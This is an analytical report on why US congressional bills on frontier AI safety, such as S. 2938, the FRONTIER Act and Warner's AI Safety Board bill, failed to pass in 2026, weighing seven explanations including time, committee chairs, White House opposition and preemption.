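By September 15, Senate leaders were lowering expectations. Thune, the majority leader, questioned whether the bill would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

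House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of a law before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

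The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, 2026. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill and said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

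### The Cruz objection and the White House accord

Later that day, Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. His bill, which did not yet have a number, would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have 30 days to report most incidents, but 72 hours when national security was in imminent danger.

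Cruz objected, and the request failed. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026) reports his reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared concerns about AI safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk.

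Cruz had a fair point about haste. Unanimous consent allows no amendments or recorded vote, and Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator through a bill that didn't yet have a number. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have held a hearing on the bill, and he had just said it wouldn't take up his own bill for at least five weeks. Warner argued that he had pared his bill down as far as possible and had not met a senator in either party who opposed acting.

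While the Senate was turning down Warner's request, President Trump was hosting AI executives at the White House, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" signed by Trump and the executives. It made each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", listed specific steps, and said that writing them into law might make sense "over time".

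Johnson, who attended the lunch, praised the companies' promise of internal controls and review but did not commit to writing a bill. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

Brian Schatz, a Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, disagreed on the Senate floor, asking whether companies heading toward some of the largest stock offerings in history would put safety ahead of the share price. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

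Warner's bill could not have become law that week even without Cruz's objection, because the House also had to pass it and Johnson had ruled out action before November. The objection mattered mainly because it kept the Senate from sending the House a finished text.

### Seven explanations

Lawmakers and commentators have offered many reasons why none of the bills has passed. The table lists each reason with the bill it explains best and one it does not explain.

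| Explanation | Explains best | Does not explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | Official dates |
| Committee chairs who would not act | S. 2938 | S. 3312 | No committee vote on record; motive inferred |
| White House preference for voluntary arrangements | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | S. 5616 | Public statements by Trump and Johnson |
| Preemption | Great American AI Act draft | S. 2938 | Statements by lawmakers and critics |
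| Lobbying and campaign money | S. 2938, weakly | S. 5616 | Mostly inferred |
| Disputes over jurisdiction | Great American AI Act draft | AI Safety Board bill | Inferred from the bills' subjects and referrals |
| Disagreement on the merits | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | S. 3312 | Senators' own statements |

### Too little time

The sponsors introduced S. 5616 only 15 days before the Congress ended, with Christmas in between, which left too little time to pass it. A contested bill can take more than a week of Senate floor time even after a committee has approved it, because the rules require waiting periods and allow up to 30 hours of debate at more than one stage. The sponsors had published their framework in April 2024 and spent about eight months turning it into a bill, so they were partly responsible for the late introduction. Romney had offered the bill only as a starting point.

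S. 2938 was introduced 461 days before the end of the 119th Congress, which gave it about 30 times as many days as S. 5616 had.

The short calendar, a common explanation in September 2026, made it easier to stop a contested bill but doesn't explain why the bill was contested. Leaders could still find time for a bill when they wanted it or when nobody objected. Two more of Warner's bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service, passed the Senate at about the time Cruz blocked the third. On September 16 the House passed a bill on how utilities charge data centers for new power, according to an Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast carried.

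### Committee chairs

Cruz has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025, so he has controlled what happens to S. 2938 since it was introduced. At an earlier hearing he called government guidance documents on AI "something out of Orwell", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that he saw even testing regimes as unnecessary at best. He argued that AI engineers could build the technology responsibly without bureaucrats, and that state legislatures threatened to impose heavy compliance costs on start-ups.

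A chair with these views presumably had little interest in a mandatory testing program, but none of his reported statements explains why S. 2938 has not had a vote. When Blackburn joined the bill, Chemical Facility Security News wrote that she might have enough influence as a subcommittee chair to get it considered. Six months later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

Committee approval has not been enough to get an AI bill to the floor in either chamber. Cantwell's committee approved S. 3312 with five months of the Congress left, but took 140 days to file the text with the full Senate, leaving 16 days for a vote. The House bills that Saxena counted had also cleared their committees.

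Cruz said he wanted to advance the Thune–Klobuchar bill but lacked bipartisan agreement. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in the 119th Congress, so a bill they all supported would still have needed seven more votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. A bill approved in committee along party lines therefore couldn't have passed the Senate.

### The White House

President Trump's opposition is the best documented of the seven explanations. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and argued that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them and that China was planning no restrictions. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

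Johnson similarly argued that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. But the FRONTIER Act would not impose a moratorium. Except in an emergency, it would let developers train and release any model if they met the bill's registration, reporting and audit requirements. Johnson's argument is a reason to oppose a pause, but it mostly doesn't address the case for reporting.

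But his opposition was enough to keep the bill off the floor. The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. Members can force a vote over his objection only if 218 of them sign a petition, and the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors. Bullock noted in July that neither Obernolte nor Trahan seemed to have the backing of party leaders. In September, however, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as evidence of what his party was doing on AI.

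The White House prefers arrangements that the president can start, change or drop without Congress, and not all of them are voluntary. In June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. According to Bullock, senior officials had even considered mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. By December, a White House body was giving developers a deadline to hire auditors. Trump's September post fits this preference, since he added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

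Executive action has also made it harder for Congress to write a law. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave House members few details of the national standard the administration planned to recommend, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Trump's June executive order on frontier models surprised senators while they were discussing legislation. "Give me a few days back here to put everything together again," Sen. Mike Rounds told Semafor.

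In August the administration announced that it had finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Senators who don't know what companies have already agreed to do can't easily judge what a statute would add. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Warner, had written to the administration about its "unpredictable approach".

None of this applies to S. 5616, which Romney introduced while Joe Biden was still president. Biden's administration had required developers to report.

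### Preemption

Republican leaders have wanted a federal law to displace state AI laws, and many Democrats have refused to accept that condition. Republicans also helped defeat the first large attempt, a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, and Semafor attributes the failure of that year's effort to opposition within the Republican Party.

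The Great American AI Act draft was a compromise in which Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted audits and incident reports, and Trahan accepted preemption. House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought most AI safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if it displaced only the state laws that its own duties replaced. But he thought its wording went much further and would also displace child safety laws with strong political support.

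Republicans who favor preemption disagree about how much they want. "Where is the level?" Sen. Cynthia Lummis asked in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), adding that her colleagues had not really settled on an answer.

Narrowing its preemption clause in July did not win the FRONTIER Act enough support to pass. In September, Roll Call reported that preemption made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. It described a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, which sounds more like the June draft than the July bill, so some of the opposition may have been to wording the sponsors had already changed.

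As long as bills need 60 votes in the Senate, one that omits preemption can fail for lack of Republican support, just as one with broad preemption can fail for lack of Democrats. Cruz objected to Warner's bill partly because he wanted federal standards to address state laws. The December texts omit preemption, and so far they have one Republican sponsor between them, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The omission is a likely reason that Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, but Hashim and colleagues don't report his reason.

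Preemption cannot explain why some of the bills have stalled, and S. 2938 is the clearest example. It has Republican and Democratic sponsors and no provision to displace state law, but it has gone more than 14 months without passing.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have tried to influence federal policy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's unpublished framework in late July 2026 and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress that fall. In June, Semafor reported that lobbying around the Obernolte–Trahan deal was intensifying, and its reporters thought the deal was unlikely to succeed.

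Campaign money has come from both sides of the debate. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has lobbied for several of the bills, co-founded the Public First network. Irwin, one of Hashim's co-authors, expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

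It is much harder to show that any of this stopped a particular bill. Chemical Facility Security News predicted in March that industry opposition might block S. 2938, but that was one commentator's inference, and a simpler explanation is that the committee chair disliked testing programs. Federal lobbying reports would not settle the question, because they list how much a client spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not whether the client supported or opposed them.

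Cruz called for "independent judges", and Anthropic's draft, which became public about a week later, would also have had a federal judge decide whether to block a model. The resemblance could come from lobbying or from a conservative senator's ordinary distrust of agencies, and no published evidence favors either explanation.

AI executives have also called for regulation, which makes it harder to argue that the industry blocked these bills. Trump complained in September that AI leaders wanted too much regulation. But a company can support regulation in general while opposing the strict parts of a specific bill, as critics accused Anthropic of doing. Money probably matters most in private decisions that leave little record, such as which bills congressional leaders never schedule. There is too little public evidence to rank it above the other causes.

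Industry lobbying explains the failure of S. 5616 less well than that of the other bills. Sen. Jerry Moran said that he and his colleagues had written it after hearing from the technology industry, and Sen. Maggie Hassan's office promised a "presumption of approval" for new models. The bill was introduced with 15 days left in the Congress, so opponents did not need to spend money to stop it.

### Jurisdiction

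An AI bill can fall under several committees at once, and each may want changes. The Great American AI Act draft, for example, would probably have gone to at least four House committees because it had sections on schools, labor data, research computing and cybersecurity. Filing the frontier provisions separately, as the FRONTIER Act, cut the number to two. The second committee received the bill "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker", which gave Johnson another way to control its pace.

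However, the idea that committee jurisdiction has slowed these bills is inferred from the bills themselves rather than from any reported dispute. Obernolte sits on both committees that received the FRONTIER Act, which should have made cooperation easier. S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee although it would create an Energy Department program, but its sponsors have not publicly blamed the referral for the delay. Don Beyer did say in the November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were working with the "committees of jurisdiction", so they evidently see jurisdiction as something to manage.

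Warner's request on September 29 avoided the committees entirely and failed anyway.

### Disagreement on the merits

The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill had the strongest backing of any AI proposal in the 119th Congress, with support from the Senate majority leader, the chair of the relevant committee and a senior Democrat. It stalled because the senators involved disagreed about what it should do. Cruz wanted it to give judges a role and preempt state laws. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts on testing. Cantwell, whose support would have helped win over other Democrats, opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

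The gap was narrower than some of Cruz's earlier statements suggest. He had seen no need for testing regimes, but by September he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. By then the debate was about who should hold power over a dangerous model and what proof they would need, and no longer about whether the federal government should have any such power.

The parties are also divided internally. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers "all over the map", though Democrats generally favored heavier regulation. Among Republicans, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release on the same day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write the first rules, with some form of certification, and Congress perhaps to codify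 them later. Among Democrats, Warner disagreed with Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez about a proposed moratorium, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

That March article also listed disputes over children's online safety, copyright and data centers. These make a broad AI package difficult to pass because each subject adds its own opponents. A narrow bill avoids these disputes but gives a senator who wants something else, such as preemption, less reason to agree. Cruz responded to Warner's narrow bill by saying that federal standards also had to address state laws.

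S. 3312 had eight sponsors, four from each party, and a committee approved it. Lack of time explains its failure much better than disagreement on the merits does.

The best-supported explanation for why the 2026 bills have not passed combines two causes. Senators could not agree on preemption or on who should judge a model, and the president's hostility gave Republican leaders little reason to push them toward a compromise. The shortage of time followed from both, since Thune and Johnson could have delayed the recess if they had wanted a vote in September.

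### The position on December 6, 2026

Congress returned after the election without a deal. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three "serious" frontier AI bills: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. They did not include the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill.

Cantwell had published her own position on October 7. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles, including enforceable standards, continuous testing, disclosure and international cooperation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape test environments. Open-source models would have their own standards. A developer could not release a covered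 model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the rules. Developers would also have to report serious failures.

Cantwell's framework has no legal text yet, so she would still have to decide which models it covers and what happens if an audit takes too long. It calls for an audit before release, which makes it stricter than the July FRONTIER Act and closer to the MONITOR Act.

The framework matters more since the midterms. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, and Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee until 2025, is in line to lead it again. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that AI industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

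New leadership will remove some obstacles. Cruz will no longer decide which bills the Commerce Committee takes up, and Johnson will no longer control the House floor. But any senator can still block a request for unanimous consent, and Republicans will have enough votes to sustain a filibuster. Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a reporting law would need Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

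Some Republicans may be willing to support a bill. Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act, argued in a December essay for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. In a companion essay, Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

Democrats may also reorganize how Congress handles AI legislation. Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan House select committee on AI, and in July IAPP relayed a report that party leaders were having preliminary discussions about such a group. Select committees can usually hold hearings and recommend bills but not send them to the floor, so this one might bring more attention to AI without reducing the number of committees involved. The value of a proposed Senate AI committee would likewise depend on whether it could write legislation.

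The annual defense bill is the one large measure that Congress nearly always finishes, so lawmakers are tempted to attach other proposals to it. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that lawmakers were considering adding tighter chip export controls to the bill. It is unclear whether the bill will include any reporting requirement for frontier developers.

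The end of the 119th Congress will affect each text differently:

| Text | Form on December 6, 2026 | On January 3, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, H.R. 8094, AI Incident Reporting Act, July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced bills | Lapse |
| Secure AI Development Act, Senate disclosure bill | Senate bills | Lapse |
| AI Safety Board bill | Senate bill, blocked on September 29 | Lapses |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service | Lapses after one month |
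| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan's text; unclear whether she has filed it | Lapses if filed |
| SAFE AI Act; rest of the Great American AI Act | Discussion drafts | Nothing to lapse; sponsors can file them at any time |
| Cantwell framework | Framework | Nothing to lapse; needs legal text first |

Schiff or Trahan could reintroduce a bill in the first days of January, since doing so takes little more than a sponsor and a printed text. The delay is a bigger problem than the work of reintroduction. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, so even if it passed both chambers and was signed by July 2027, they would not begin until January 2029.
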